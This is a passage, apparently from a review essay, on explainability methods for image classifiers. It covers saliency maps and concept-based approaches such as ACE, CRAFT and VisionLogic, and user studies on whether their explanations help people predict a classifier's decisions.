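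The defence is weaker on the first step, because the map has to suggest the right edit. Colin and colleagues showed that maps can do this for a visible cue, by helping people discover that a network was using the background. Adebayo and colleagues' participants did not reliably discover a cue they had no reason to expect. A map also cannot mark a tag that is not in the picture, so the engineer has to look at tagged images, and at maps for the class that the tag favours. The engineer could instead skip the map and try a standard list of edits on every classifier, such as removing text, blurring the background and changing colours. That would catch the tag and the blur, but not a fault that none of the edits tests for.

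### Giving the highlighted part a name

Concept-based methods try to identify what the network responds to, which the maps leave out. TCAV requires the user to propose a concept, while later methods search for concepts automatically. ACE cuts many images of a class into segments, groups segments that the network responds to similarly (one group might contain thirty pieces of snow), and scores each group with TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues expect ACE to find a tag but not a blur, because it can only group what the segmentation separates. *CRAFT* (2022) repeatedly splits concepts into more specific ones and combines them with maps that show where each appears in an image.

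Readers are usually shown a concept as a row of example images and have to work out what the images have in common. *FaCT* (2025) tested whether maps of the concept's location make this easier. Participants saw the ten images that activated a concept most strongly, with or without a map on each, and rated how interpretable the concept was on a five-point scale. The maps raised the ratings of some simple patterns substantially, by 2.5 points for a concept for upward-facing curves and by 3.0 points for a background concept.

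People may agree on a name that has little to do with how the network uses the concept. *ConEx* (2026) measures this agreement by showing participants a picture with one concept highlighted. They choose the matching concept from five candidates and describe each concept they recognise in one or two words. Different people describe a good concept similarly, and their descriptions differ from those of neighbouring concepts. If everyone writes "ear", the concept is clear to people, but the network might still respond to the dark edge that most ears happen to have.

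Other recent studies also measure something besides what people know about the classifier. In *MorphoSHAP*, 43 participants saw a heatmap and a picture showing only the highlighted parts, and had to name the object. This tests whether those parts are enough for a person to recognise it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from three differently trained networks for how sufficient they were and how much they increased trust. A clean map of the object could score well in both studies even if the network relied on the background. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* compares maps with recordings of where people look. This comparison would penalise a correct map whenever the network uses something that people ignore.

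*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) returns to the task of predicting the classifier, combining concepts with image edits. The method takes the values that enter a network's last layer and adds up their contributions to the class scores, largest first, until these alone give the original answer. For a ResNet-50, one value was typically enough. The method then makes a region map for that value rather than for the class, blurs the highlighted area and checks whether the value drops below a threshold. If it does not, the method adds less strongly highlighted areas and tries again. A person then looks at the areas that passed this test in many pictures and decides what they have in common. Because blurring removes detail but keeps most of the colour, the test gives slightly more information about what in the area matters than covering it with a grey square would.

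The name a person chooses for a value may apply to only one class. In one of the networks, a ConvNeXt, a single value contributed to the explanations of 534 of the 1,000 classes, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that such a value can represent different things in different classes.

They tested the method on 465 people, using Colin and colleagues' task and measure of usefulness. Participants who saw its explanations predicted the classifier significantly better than those who saw ACE or CRAFT explanations, on both huskies versus wolves and otters versus beavers. ACE's usefulness score was 1.01 on the first pair, hardly better than no explanation, and 0.96 on the second, worse than no explanation. The study compared whole methods, so it does not show how much of the advantage came from the edits.

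The third pair was again kit foxes and red foxes, and no method did better than showing no explanation. This is weaker evidence against concepts than it seems, because the group without explanations was already right about 86 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement. In Colin and colleagues' study, the equivalent figure was 60 per cent. The new fox task was evidently much easier than the one on which attribution maps had failed, so it does not settle whether concepts would have helped in the earlier one.
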